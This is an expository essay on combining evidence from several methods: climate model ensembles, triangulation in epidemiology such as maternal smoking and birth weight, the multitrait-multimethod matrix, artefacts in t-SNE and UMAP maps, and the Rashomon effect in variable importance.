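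Defenders of robustness can still say that a result doesn't depend on an assumption if it survives a change to that assumption, and that a single model could never show this. If observations support the core that the models share, they also lend some support to what follows from it. The critics are right that agreement can't test anything the models have in common, and that the number of models is a poor measure of the agreement's value. Dethier goes further than other defenders, arguing that agreement among suitably varied models confirms a hypothesis just as agreement among experiments does. This is easiest to accept when there is separate evidence that each model tracks the thing in question.

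### Climate model ensembles

Climate scientists often rely on agreement between models. A survey that Schupbach cites found 118 articles in six leading journals since 1990 that used such agreement to support their results. The models share a core of well-tested physics, including the laws of motion and heat. But their grid cells are typically 50 to 100 km wide, too coarse to include individual clouds, so each model has simplified rules for how clouds behave on average.

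Agreement therefore supports some conclusions better than others. The philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd points to 14 models that all treat greenhouse gases as a key cause of warming. Laboratory measurements of how these gases absorb heat independently support that shared part of the models. The exact amount of warming depends much more on the models' rules for clouds, which differ and have weaker support.

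Even climate models that differ aren't developed separately. Modelling centres borrow each other's code, and those that write their own still read the same papers and compare their results with the same observations. *On the Meaning of Independence in Climate Science* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2017) proposes using the ordinary statistical definition, under which two models are independent if learning the output of one doesn't change what a researcher expects from the other.

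Under this definition, whether two models are independent depends on what the researcher already knows. Someone who knows nothing about climate models learns a lot about one model from seeing another. Someone who already knows the average and spread of the whole ensemble may learn almost nothing, unless the two models share code. But even models that are independent in this sense can all be wrong in the same direction, because the definition doesn't require their average to be close to the truth.

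The uncertainty of a model average depends heavily on how the models relate to the truth. Suppose 25 models have an average climate sensitivity of 3 °C and a standard deviation of 0.7 °C. If each model's estimate is the truth plus an independent error, the standard error of the mean is 0.7/√25, or 0.14 °C, and a 95% interval is about 3 ± 0.3 °C. If the truth is instead like one more draw from the same distribution as the models, the interval is about 3 ± 1.5 °C, and adding more models hardly narrows it.

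In the second case, every model's error includes the same distance between the truth and the centre of the distribution. That distance contributes half the variance of each error, so the error correlation is 0.5 and the effective number of models cannot exceed two.

*Model Dependence in Multi-Model Climate Ensembles* (Abramowitz and colleagues, 2019) reviews ways to deal with models that resemble each other. Researchers can give near-copies less weight, or select a smaller, more varied set. Suppose three models with shared code give climate sensitivities of 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 °C, and two unrelated ones give 2.5 and 3.0 °C. The plain average is 3.5 °C. Counting the three related models as one lowers it to 3.2 °C.

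That correction makes sense if the three models agree because they share code. But researchers who judge similarity only by the models' outputs may penalise models that agree because they are all correct. Knowing how the models were built therefore helps, but it doesn't settle how much weight each should get, since two teams can copy a good component as easily as a bad one.

Researchers can test a weighting scheme by treating one model as if it were the real world. They use its simulated past to choose weights for the others, and then check whether the weighted average predicts its simulated future better than a plain average does. They should leave out the model's close relatives, because including them would make the test too easy. Even then, the test can't detect an error that every model shares, because the stand-in for the real world has the same error.

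*When Is an Ensemble Like a Sample?* (2022), also by Dethier, argues that using statistics on climate ensembles requires the same justification as using them on anything else. Researchers have to show that their statistical assumptions describe how the models' outputs relate to the real quantity, and those assumptions may hold for some quantities but not others.

Observations can partly test whether the truth is like one more draw from the distribution that produced the 25 models. If it is, the observed value should fall outside the range of all 25 in about 2 cases out of 26. If it falls outside much more often, the models are too similar or share a bias. Rainfall and temperature records allow this check for the climate of the past century, but an ensemble that passes may still have too narrow a range for a much warmer world, where clouds could behave in ways the models have not been tested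 on.

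## Combining methods whose biases are unrelated

Climate modelers borrow so much from each other's models that it is hard to find one whose errors are unrelated to the rest. Researchers in health and psychology can often study one question with methods that go wrong for quite different reasons, such as a survey, a trial, a comparison of siblings and a genetic analysis. *Triangulation* means answering one question with methods whose main biases are unrelated. The word comes from surveying, where surveyors calculate a distance that is hard to measure directly from easier measurements made elsewhere.

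### Why repeating a study is not enough

Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, give rules for using triangulation to find the causes of disease. Researchers should compare at least two approaches to the same causal question, and allow for differences in the timing and duration of exposure to the supposed cause. They should also name each approach's main biases and, where possible, their direction. Ideally, some of the biases raise the estimate and others lower it.

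For example, suppose researchers ask people with bowel cancer about their past habits. Comparing their answers with those of healthy people may exaggerate a risk, because patients tend to over-report habits they have heard are dangerous. People with other cancers should have similar recall, so the researchers could compare against them instead. But a habit that also causes those other cancers will look less dangerous than it is. If a habit looks harmful in both comparisons, neither bias can easily explain the result.

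Replicating a study with new data and much the same method protects against chance, but the repeat has the same bias as the original. In Britain, better-off mothers are more likely to breastfeed, and, for reasons other than breastfeeding, their children are less likely to be obese. Wealth is therefore a *confounder*, meaning that it affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. A hundred British surveys could all find that breastfed children are thinner, and a meta-analysis that pooled them would give a very precise but wrong estimate of how much breastfeeding reduces obesity.

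Lawlor and colleagues instead looked for studies in which wealth would have a different effect. In five poorer countries, where better-off mothers were no more likely to breastfeed, breastfed children were not thinner. A trial in Belarus assigned 17,046 mothers to a programme promoting breastfeeding or to usual care. The programme increased breastfeeding a lot, but the children's body mass index was no different at age six or eleven.

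A *negative control* is an outcome that the supposed cause can't plausibly affect. In one study, British families with breastfed children reported fewer pigeons getting into their homes, and this link was as strong as the one between breastfeeding and obesity. The pigeon link presumably reflected the families' circumstances, so the obesity link probably did too.

Running several statistical methods on the same survey would not have exposed the problem. These methods adjust for measured confounders in different ways, but most miss the same unmeasured ones.

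### How much a second method adds

Suppose a method gives a positive result for 80% of true hypotheses and 20% of false ones, and a hypothesis starts with an even chance of being true. After one positive result, its probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. If a second, independent method with the same rates also gives a positive result, the probability is 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%.

Suppose that half of the false hypotheses carry a shared artefact that forces both methods to give the same answer. Each method is still positive for 20% of false hypotheses, but both are positive for 20% of those with the artefact and 4% of the rest, which averages 12%. After two positive results, the probability that the hypothesis is true is therefore 0.64/(0.64 + 0.12), or only 84%.

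If the artefact affects every method, more unanimous results eventually make things worse.

| Methods used, all positive | Probability if independent | Probability with the shared artefact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 77% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 52% |

Ten independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would all support a true hypothesis only 11% of the time. If a shared artefact makes all ten support a false hypothesis 10% of the time, unanimous support hardly helps to tell a true hypothesis from a false one. Eight positive results out of ten would be almost conclusive evidence for the hypothesis, because the artefact in this example never produces a mixed result.

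Knowing the direction of a method's bias also helps in judging how strongly a result supports a hypothesis. A method that tends to find effects might give positive results for 90% of true hypotheses and 40% of false ones, so a positive result raises a hypothesis's probability from 50% to only 69%. A method that tends to miss effects might give positive results for 60% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones, so a positive result raises the probability from 50% to 92%.

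### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Psychologists met this problem when they tried to measure personality. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between two very similar ways of measuring a trait, from validity, which is agreement between two very different ways. A questionnaire that gives the same score every week may be reliably measuring how people fill in questionnaires rather than the trait.

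To separate the trait from the method, a psychologist measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations. The table below shows part of an example Campbell and Fiske took from a study of schoolchildren. Classmates rated each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test was supposed to measure the same traits.

| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, test | Honesty, test |
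|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, test | **0.13** | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, test | 0.06 | **0.12** | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities. The bold ones are validities, the correlations between two methods' measurements of the same trait. There are four checks:

- The validities should be clearly above zero.
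- Each should be higher than the correlations in its row and column that involve a different trait and a different method.
- Each should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should be related to each other in the same way whichever method measures them.

These measures do badly. The test's courtesy score correlates slightly more with classmates' ratings of honesty (0.14) than with their ratings of courtesy (0.13). Classmates' ratings of the two traits correlate at 0.74, almost as high as the reliabilities, so the children were apparently judging whether they liked somebody.

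The validity is low partly because the word test is so noisy. Two measures of courtesy with reliabilities of 0.82 and 0.28 would have a correlation of only about √(0.82 × 0.28), or 0.48, even if random error were their only flaw. Dividing by that maximum raises the validity from 0.13 to 0.27, which is still poor. The same correction raises the correlation between classmates' two ratings from 0.74 to 0.91.

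Campbell and Fiske found that such results were common, and that psychologists seldom noticed them because they rarely published a full matrix. Someone who saw only the classmates' ratings might have concluded that courteous children are honest.

### Wimsatt's multiple determination

The philosopher William Wimsatt extended the idea well beyond psychology in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981). He used "multiple determination" for any attempt to detect, measure or derive the same thing in several independent ways. The term covers seeing and touching an object as well as Levins's comparison of models. An investigator looks for what stays the same across these ways, finds where the agreement stops, and explains why.

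Wimsatt uses reliability theory, which engineers developed for machines with many parts, to explain why combining independent arguments helps. If an argument has ten steps and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that the whole argument is sound is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If three independent arguments of this kind support the same conclusion, the chance that at least one is sound is about 94%.

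Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when people wrongly assume that different methods are independent. If the three arguments share one step, the chance that at least one is sound falls to 90%. Adding more arguments that use that step can never raise it above 95%.

### Does smoking in pregnancy make babies lighter?

Women who smoke during pregnancy have lighter babies, but they also differ from other women in income, diet and general health. Researchers have tried at least four ways to separate the effect of smoking from these differences.

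*Revisiting the Effect of Maternal Smoking during Pregnancy on Offspring Birthweight* (Juárez and Merlo, 2013) begins with an ordinary regression on 677,922 Swedish babies born at full term. After adjustment for the mother's age, marital status and several other factors, babies of women who smoked one to nine cigarettes a day throughout pregnancy were 221 g lighter than those of non-smokers, and babies of heavier smokers were 303 g lighter. Unmeasured disadvantages among the smokers probably make both figures too large.

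They then compared siblings whose mother's recorded smoking had changed between pregnancies. Siblings share a mother and usually a home, so comparing them removes much of the confounding. The differences fell to 162 g for light smoking and 226 g for heavy smoking, about a quarter less than before.

Sibling comparisons have biases of their own. A mother who gives up smoking may also start to eat better, which would exaggerate the effect of smoking. Errors in recorded smoking tend to understate it, and they matter more among siblings because the analysis depends on differences within a family. The Swedish sample also looks less suitable than its description suggests. Fewer than 8,000 of its 62,941 births involved any recorded smoking, so most of the 28,768 mothers can't have had one pregnancy with recorded smoking and one without. Missing information seems to account for many of the supposed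 changes in smoking between pregnancies.

A third approach, Mendelian randomisation, uses the fact that people inherit gene variants more or less at random. One variant makes smokers smoke more heavily but should not affect people who don't smoke. Yang, Millard and Davey Smith (2019), in *Proxy gene-by-environment Mendelian randomization study confirms a causal effect of maternal smoking*, looked for this variant in British adults who had reported their own birth weight. Among those whose mothers had smoked around the time of the birth, each copy of the variant was associated with a birth weight 18 g lower (95% interval 9 to 26 g), while among those whose mothers hadn't smoked, the difference was only 2 g and could have been due to chance.

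The main worry with this method is that a variant might affect birth weight other than through smoking, but then it should have done so among the children of non-smokers too. A subtler problem is that the variant was slightly more common among people whose mothers had smoked, so dividing the sample by mothers' smoking could create a false association whose direction is hard to predict.

The 18 g is the effect of a small difference in how much smokers smoke, rather than the effect of being a smoker. It also underestimates the effect of that difference, because the researchers had the children's genes instead of the mothers'. Each extra copy in a child predicts, on average, only half an extra copy in the mother, so the effect of each copy in the mother is probably closer to 36 g. *Associations of maternal quitting, reducing, and continuing smoking during pregnancy* reports that a closely related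 variant was linked to a lower estimated fetal weight as early as 20 weeks among women who went on smoking.

Finally, researchers can run trials. They can't ethically tell women to smoke, but they can offer a random half of pregnant smokers extra help to quit. In one British trial, offering money raised the proportion who quit from 8.6% to 22.5%, and babies in the group offered money were 21 g heavier on average. If the offer raised birth weight only among babies of the additional 13.9% who quit, those babies must have gained an average of about 21/0.139, or 151 g. Tappin, Lee and colleagues (2025) combined trials of this kind in *Financial Rewards for Smoking Cessation During Pregnancy and Birth Weight*. Offering money raised average birth weight by 46 g, and quitting because of the money raised it by an estimated 206 g.

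That second figure has a 95% interval from −69 to 481 g. It will also be too high if some women cut down without quitting, because the calculation attributes their babies' gains to the women who quit. An older set of trials suggests this can matter. *Reducing stillbirths* describes a review in which programmes got about 6 in 100 smokers to stop and raised average birth weight by 33 g. The same division gives 550 g per quitter, far more than the loss that even heavy smoking appears to cause in the Swedish data. On the other hand, women in the trials had already smoked for part of their pregnancies, so quitting could recover only some of the lost weight.

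| Method | Estimate | Expected direction of the main biases |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 221 g lighter (light smoking), 303 g (heavy) | Too large |
| Sibling comparison | 162 g lighter (light), 226 g (heavy) | Too large if other habits change as well, too small if records are wrong |
| Mendelian randomisation | 18 g lighter per copy if the mother smoked, 2 g if not | Uncertain |
| Trials of rewards | 206 g heavier after quitting | Too large if others cut down, too small because quitting comes late |

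All four methods find that smoking lowers birth weight, and no single bias could plausibly have produced all the results. A mother's income can't change her genes, and neither her income nor her genes can affect which group of a trial she joins. The evidence for the effect is therefore very strong. Its size is less certain, but the smaller estimate from the sibling comparison suggests that ordinary regression somewhat overstates it.

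### Du Bois and the purist

The smoking researchers knew a good deal about each method's weaknesses. In the 1890s, the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois had much less information when he estimated the incomes of Black households in Philadelphia. He had each family's estimate, typical pay for their occupations, the working time they had lost, and the look of the home. He doubted all four, so he based each estimate on at least three of them, usually giving most weight to what the family had told him.

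Du Bois didn't explain why combining doubtful methods should help. A *purist* would object that a researcher should find the right method and ignore the rest. Heesen, Bright and Zucker (2016) answer this objection with three theorems in *Vindicating methodological triangulation*. The theorems assume that each method independently picks one of several possible answers. The triangulator accepts the most popular answer and breaks ties at random.

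In the first theorem, every method has the same chance of picking the correct answer, and that chance is higher than for any wrong answer. With at least three methods, the triangulator is right more often than someone who uses a single method. This extends Condorcet's jury theorem to questions with more than two answers. Suppose there are four income brackets, and each of three methods picks the right one a third of the time and each wrong one equally often. The triangulator is right 29 times in 81, or 36%, compared with 33% for a single method.

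The second theorem strongly favors the purist by assuming that one method is perfect and all the others are guesses. Triangulating is worse than using the perfect method, but it is better than choosing a method at random, which is the best a purist can do without knowing which one is perfect. With one perfect method, two that guess and four brackets, the triangulator is right 9 times in 16 and the purist 8 times in 16.

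The purist's chance of being right is the average share of methods that give the correct answer. The triangulator is right when the perfect method gives the winning answer. Because the other methods are equally likely to give any of the answers, every method has the same chance of giving the winning one, and that chance equals the average share of methods that give it. The winning answer never gets fewer votes than the correct answer, so the triangulator is right at least as often as the purist.

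The third theorem covers a good method that is imperfect. If that method is right a third of the time and two other methods guess among four brackets, the triangulator is right 41 times in 144 and the random purist 40 times. Running three studies instead of one therefore improves accuracy only slightly.

Heesen and colleagues leave correlated errors for future work, but the effect of such errors is easy to calculate in their second example. Suppose that the two guessing methods give the same guess with probability *c* and otherwise guess independently. The triangulator is right with probability (9 − 5*c*)/16, and the purist is still right half the time, so triangulation is worse once *c* exceeds one fifth. If those two methods instead always pick the same wrong bracket, the triangulator is never right, while the purist is right a third of the time.

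The theorems assume that no method does worse than guessing. Heesen and colleagues argue that a method worse than guessing would be useful, because people could use it to rule answers out. But a researcher could do that only after discovering the bias, and the triangulator they describe doesn't know which methods to trust.

In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin recommends withholding judgement when the methods disagree rather than forcing an answer. In the example with one perfect method and two independent guessers, all three give different answers 6 times in 16, and picking one of them is right a third of the time. A triangulator who answers only when at least two methods agree is right in 70% of those cases. Withholding judgement is sensible for a historian, but a government that has to set a poverty rate may need an estimate for every household.

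### Methods that answer different questions

Different methods often measure slightly different quantities, so their estimates may differ even when none is biased. Gutierrez, Glymour and Davey Smith (2025), in *Evidence triangulation in health research*, give the example of LDL cholesterol, which clogs arteries gradually. A trial might lower it for five years, whereas a gene variant lowers it from birth. For the same difference in cholesterol, the reduction in heart disease is about 40% as large in trials as in genetic studies.

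Lawlor and colleagues expected bias to exaggerate the effect of blood pressure on heart disease in trials and cohort studies, but not in a genetic study. Yet the genetic estimate was the largest and the trial estimate the smallest. This order makes sense if the effect builds up over time, because the genetic analysis covered about 55 years of lower blood pressure, the cohorts 13 and the trials 5.

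This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results, and researchers could use differences in timing to excuse almost any disagreement. Ideally, the explanation should predict the result of another study.

Timing explained less in a second example, about glucose in pregnancy. In ordinary regressions, which covered roughly the last 13 weeks, a glucose level 1 mmol/l higher was associated with about 115 g of extra birth weight. If the effect builds up steadily, 40 weeks would give about 350 g, consistent with the genetic estimate of over 300 g. But a trial covering only 11 weeks also gave over 300 g. Lawlor and colleagues suspected that the trial's figure was too high, because nobody had monitored glucose in the control group, and they called for more evidence.

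### Shared biases and selected agreement

Two methods can look very different and still share a bias. Statins lower LDL cholesterol by blocking an enzyme, and some gene variants reduce the activity of the same enzyme. If blocking the enzyme also protects the heart in a way unrelated to LDL, a statin trial and a study of those variants would both exaggerate the benefit of lowering LDL. Lawlor and colleagues recommend using variants that act through a different pathway.

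Some biases come from the topic rather than the study design. People are unlikely to develop dementia before old age. If drinking kills some people before then, the drinkers who survive may be unusually healthy, which could affect cohort, twin and genetic studies alike. Gutierrez and colleagues accept that methods may share biases nobody has noticed, and recommend looking for evidence from other kinds of data.

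Agreement is also weaker evidence when a researcher has selected it. Suppose one method has given a positive result, and a researcher then tries five more of the quality described earlier and reports only one that agrees. If the hypothesis is false, at least one of five independent methods will still support it 67% of the time. The reported agreement therefore raises the probability that the hypothesis is true from 80% to only 86%, instead of the 94% that unselected agreement would give.

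*Causal inference with observational data* therefore recommends choosing the methods in advance, and *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* treats planning as part of triangulation. Researchers can also register their plans publicly before analysing the data. Gutierrez and colleagues think this would help in principle, but note that nobody has properly assessed its benefits and drawbacks for triangulation.

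### When the methods disagree

Averaging makes little sense when methods disagree because of bias, since the result would depend on how many studies of each kind happened to exist. If one method is known to overestimate an effect and another to underestimate it, the true effect probably lies between their estimates, apart from random error. Gutierrez and colleagues also suggest using the disagreement to decide what to study next.

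Their main example, alcohol and dementia, shows how untidy the evidence can be. In cohort studies covering 73,330 people, dementia risk was lowest among those who drank no more than 12.5 g of alcohol a day, about one drink. Wealth, health and religion affect how much people drink, so confounding could make light drinking look protective. Twin studies remove some of that confounding. A Swedish twin study found no significant difference in risk between light drinkers and non-drinkers, but in a Finnish one the risk was lowest among people who drank up to 5 g a day.

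The genetic studies also gave different results. In one, more drinking went with a higher risk of Alzheimer's disease. It found no sign that light drinking protects people who drink, but it may have had limited power to detect a curved relationship. In the other, drinking made no clear difference to the risk but seemed to bring the disease on earlier.

This evidence doesn't establish how alcohol affects dementia, and counting studies can't settle the disagreement over light drinking. A larger twin study would help, because few twins in existing studies differed in how much they drank. Until then, a doctor has no good reason to recommend a daily glass of wine to protect the brain, since most of the apparent benefit comes from the studies most open to confounding.

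## Telling a real pattern from an artefact of the technique

A data analyst can often check a pattern in minutes by running a second technique on the same data. As with triangulation, this helps only if the second technique wouldn't go wrong in the same way as the first. Two common tasks illustrate this: drawing a flat map of data that have thousands of variables, and ranking the variables in a prediction model by importance.

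### How t-SNE and UMAP draw a map

Biologists can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of thousands of cells. To look at the results, they usually draw each cell as a dot on a flat map, with similar cells close together. The oldest way to make such a map is principal component analysis (PCA), which plots the cells along the two directions in which the data vary most.

The most popular methods today, t-SNE and UMAP, instead try to keep each point's nearest neighbours near it. t-SNE starts by converting the distance *d*ᵢⱼ from point *i* to every other point *j* into a probability:

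*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²)

Near points get high probabilities and distant ones get probabilities close to zero. The program chooses each point's scale σᵢ so that every point has about the same number of close neighbours. The analyst sets that number, called the perplexity, usually between 5 and 50.

The program then averages the two probabilities for each pair and gives the points starting positions on the map. It scores each pair by 1/(1 + squared distance on the map), rescaled so that the scores add up to 1. It then moves the points little by little until the scores match the probabilities as closely as it can. It penalises placing true neighbours far apart much more heavily than placing unrelated points close together.

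UMAP also starts from each point's nearest neighbours. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, a review of such methods by de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025), compares both programs to a physical system in which neighbours attract each other and all points repel each other. UMAP's attraction is stronger, so its clusters are tighter.

### What the algorithm can add or hide

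The size of a cluster on these maps means very little. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016), in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, mapped two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they came out about the same size. If the distances in a cluster are ten times as large, σᵢ is too, so the factor of ten cancels in the formula. Sankaran, Zhang and Meilă (2026), in *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*, got the same result from UMAP.

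The gaps between clusters are also unreliable. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses the fact that adding a constant *C* to every squared distance leaves the map unchanged. Adding *C* multiplies the top of the formula and every term on the bottom by exp(−*C*/2σᵢ²), which cancels.

Suppose the squared distance between two points is 1 if they are in the same group and 9 if they are in different groups. Points in different groups are then three times as far apart as points in the same group. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 109, so points in different groups are now only 4% farther apart. Both datasets have exactly the same t-SNE maps. Bergam and colleagues also did this with measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and the new map was practically indistinguishable from the original.

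They describe this as exaggeration, which is fair if a reader takes the gap as a measure of distance. But adding thousands of irrelevant, noisy genes to a dataset would also increase every squared distance by roughly the same amount, and the cell types would be as real as before. t-SNE can therefore find real groups that are barely visible in the raw distances, but the width of the gap doesn't show how distinct the groups are.

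Some clusters are artefacts of the technique. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single bell-shaped cloud in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the t-SNE map showed dramatic clusters, but at 30 the points were spread almost evenly.

t-SNE can also hide structure. In one of Bergam and colleagues' tests, adding a single point midway between two high-dimensional clusters destroyed the two-cluster picture. They also found that distant outliers often end up inside a cluster. That conflicts with *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026), which rates both methods as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, though not for comparing distances or densities. An analyst looking for outliers should therefore check the original distances. Many people seem to choose a method without much thought: of the 136 papers that Jeon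 and colleagues reviewed, 44% gave no reason for their choice.

No future program can remove all these distortions. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that, for almost all possible patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed to keep neighbours close and other points apart grows with the number of points. A flat map of a large enough dataset will therefore nearly always misplace some points.

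### Four checks on a map

Suppose an analyst sees two islands on a t-SNE map and wonders whether they are separate types of cell.

**Principal components.** A PCA plot can show points closer together than they are in the data, but never farther apart. A gap on the plot therefore exists in the data, although with few points and many variables it may be there by chance. Groups that overlap on the plot may still be separate in the data. When de Bodt and colleagues plotted the genes of 3,450 people from 26 populations, the first two components captured only 5.8% of the variation, and some groups that overlapped on the plot were separate on the third component.

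The same PCA plot did help with a different artefact. t-SNE and UMAP may place a child whose parents come from different continents inside one parent's cluster, which makes populations look more separate than they are. On the PCA plot, many people with mixed ancestry lay between the groups their ancestors came from.

**Clustering in the original space** is often not an independent check on the map. Chari and Pachter (2023), in *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, point out that the standard software packages build one graph of nearest neighbours and use it both to cluster the cells and to draw the map. The clusters and the map will therefore agree even if the graph is misleading. The altered blood-cell data would also pass this check, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of any cell's neighbours.

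Testing whether the two islands differ in the genes that defined them doesn't show that they are real groups either, because splitting the data by those genes creates a difference. If an analyst splits 500 random draws from a bell curve at their average and calls the halves clusters, the averages of the two halves will differ by about 1.6 standard deviations, which will look overwhelmingly significant in a standard test.

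It is better to compare the islands on something the map didn't use. De Bodt and colleagues recommend colouring the dots by information such as each sample's collection site and date. If the islands match two collection dates, they may come from the laboratory's procedures rather than biology.

**Other seeds and settings.** Both programs can give different maps of the same data, depending on where the points start. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) shows UMAP producing different artefacts from the same dataset and default settings. When Sankaran and colleagues started UMAP from random positions, it put two groups of natural killer cells, a kind of immune cell, on opposite sides of the map, although the groups shared many neighbours. A few more runs can reveal a chance artefact like this, but not one that appears in every run, such as the equalising of cluster sizes.

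Changing the perplexity is more informative, but harder to interpret. Sankaran and colleagues mapped 2,000 cells from the hydra, a small freshwater animal. At a perplexity of 80, the map exaggerated the gaps between cell types that in fact blend into each other. At 500, it showed the blending but put some close neighbours at opposite edges of the map. A pattern that disappears at another setting may therefore still be real.

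The analyst can also run the whole procedure on data that contain no groups. One way to make such data is to shuffle each gene's values separately among the cells, which keeps the range of values for each gene but breaks the links between genes. If the map still shows islands, the original islands are poor evidence of cell types.

Shuffling destroys gradual change as well as groups, so it can't show whether the program has broken a continuous process into pieces. Chari and Pachter saw this happen when they ran UMAP on points from a rolled-up sheet. The sheet has no gaps, but at some settings the map showed separate groups. An analyst can test for this artefact with artificial data that contain a gradient but no groups.

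### The dispute over single-cell maps

Chari and Pachter think such maps do more harm than good in exploring single-cell data. They compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours on the map with its 30 nearest in the original data, scoring the difference from 0 (the same neighbours) to 1 (none in common). The average was consistently above 0.7, and a cell that scores 0.7 keeps only about 14 of its 30 neighbours.

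They also show how a map can lead to a wrong decision. Two methods of merging a pair of pancreas datasets mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but on the UMAP maps one method seemed to have mixed them well and the other hardly at all. A researcher choosing between the methods by eye would have relied on an artefact.

Another of their arguments is weaker. They write that preserving the distances between 10,000 cells to within 20% would require at least 1,842 dimensions. That number, 8 ln(10,000)/0.2², is enough for *any* 10,000 points, but many datasets need far fewer.

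The best-known argument in "The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" uses a neural network trained to arrange cells in the shape of an elephant while preserving the distances between them as well as possible. The elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as maps made with t-SNE and UMAP.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these results but objected to the measures. Both concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP aren't designed to preserve. On measures of neighbourhoods, the elephant did much worse:

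| Measure | t-SNE and UMAP | Elephant and PCA |
|---|---|---|
| How often neighbours on the map indicate a cell's type | over 90% | under 62% |
| Share of a cell's 10 nearest neighbours that the map keeps | 15% to 40% | under 5% |

Most of a cell's nearest neighbours on the map are therefore not its nearest neighbours in the original data, but they are usually of the same type. The type labels came from clustering, which might have favoured t-SNE and UMAP, so Lause and colleagues also simulated data with known types. Again, only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

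This is a good answer to the claim that the maps are arbitrary. But the simulated data contained distinct types by design, so the test shows that the maps can display types that exist, not how often they show types that don't. Both sides agree that nobody should do quantitative analysis on a flat map, but they disagree about whether to draw one. Lause and colleagues recommend maps as a source of hypotheses to check in the original data, which seems reasonable, since a false lead does little harm if somebody checks it.

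### Variable importance and the Rashomon effect

The other task, ranking variables by importance, can go wrong even when a model fits perfectly. Suppose a dataset contains two identical predictors, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and an outcome equal to twice their value. A model that predicts *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ is exactly right whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2. If neither weight can be negative, the importance of *x*₁, measured by its weight, can be anything from zero to two, and no amount of data can narrow that range.

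Software will still print one answer. Ridge regression, which penalises large squared weights, gives each predictor a weight of 1. A decision tree might use only whichever column it tries first.

Predictors that are similar but not identical cause nearly the same problem. Suppose that *x*₁ and *x*₂ each have a variance of 1, that their correlation is 0.99, and that the outcome is *x*₁ + *x*₂ plus noise with a variance of 1. The true model has an expected squared error of 1, and a model that ignores *x*₂ and predicts 2*x*₁ has one of 1.02. That difference would reach two standard errors with about 800 test cases.

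In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named this situation the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film that gives four different accounts of a murder. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) quotes Breiman's example of two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual checks but lead to different conclusions about how the world works. The *Rashomon set* contains every model of a given kind whose error is within a chosen margin of the best. For the identical predictors, the set with a margin of zero is the line *w*₁ + *w*₂ = 2.

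Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, found the effect in data on loan defaults. They measured how much each model relied on a variable by shuffling that variable's values and recording how much the model's loss, a measure of error, increased.

| Model | Accuracy | External risk score | Recent credit enquiries | Share of credit limit used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
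| Boosted trees | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Support vector machine | 72.7% | 15% | 1% | 12% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Additive risk model | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

The models are about equally accurate, given that each one's accuracy varied by two or three points between test sets. But a bank that used only logistic regression would think the share of the credit limit in use mattered most, while one that used only the additive model would think it didn't matter at all.

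Rudin and colleagues argue that noise is one cause of the effect. When outcomes are partly random, no model can perform much better than the others. They recommend finding the whole Rashomon set where possible, and software can now do this for some simple models, such as small decision trees. An analyst can then report the range of a variable's importance across all the good models. If a variable matters in every one of them, its importance doesn't come from an arbitrary choice of model. If the range runs from zero to two, the analyst should report that instead of a single number.

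### Why explanation techniques disagree

Explanation techniques can also give conflicting results for a *single* model. In the example with identical predictors, if each has a variance of 1, shuffling *x*₁ raises the expected squared error by 2*w*₁². An analyst could instead remove *x*₁ and fit a new model.

| Weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) | Added error, shuffling *x*₁ | Added error, shuffling *x*₂ | Added error, shuffling both together | Added error, removing *x*₁ and refitting |
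|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| 0, 2 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

In the first row, *x*₁ looks essential under shuffling but useless under refitting. Both results are correct. Shuffling measures how much this model relies on *x*₁, which matters to anyone who must keep the model running when a sensor fails. Refitting measures whether a new model could do without *x*₁, which matters to anyone deciding what data to collect. Shuffling both predictors together gives the same result for every model, because the data do determine how much the pair matters.

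Techniques also differ in scale. *Data Science Principles for Interpretable and Explainable AI* (Sankaran, 2024) distinguishes global explanations, which summarise a whole model, from local ones, which explain a single prediction. The partial dependence profile is a global technique. It sets a variable to each possible value in turn for everyone in the data and averages the model's predictions at each value.

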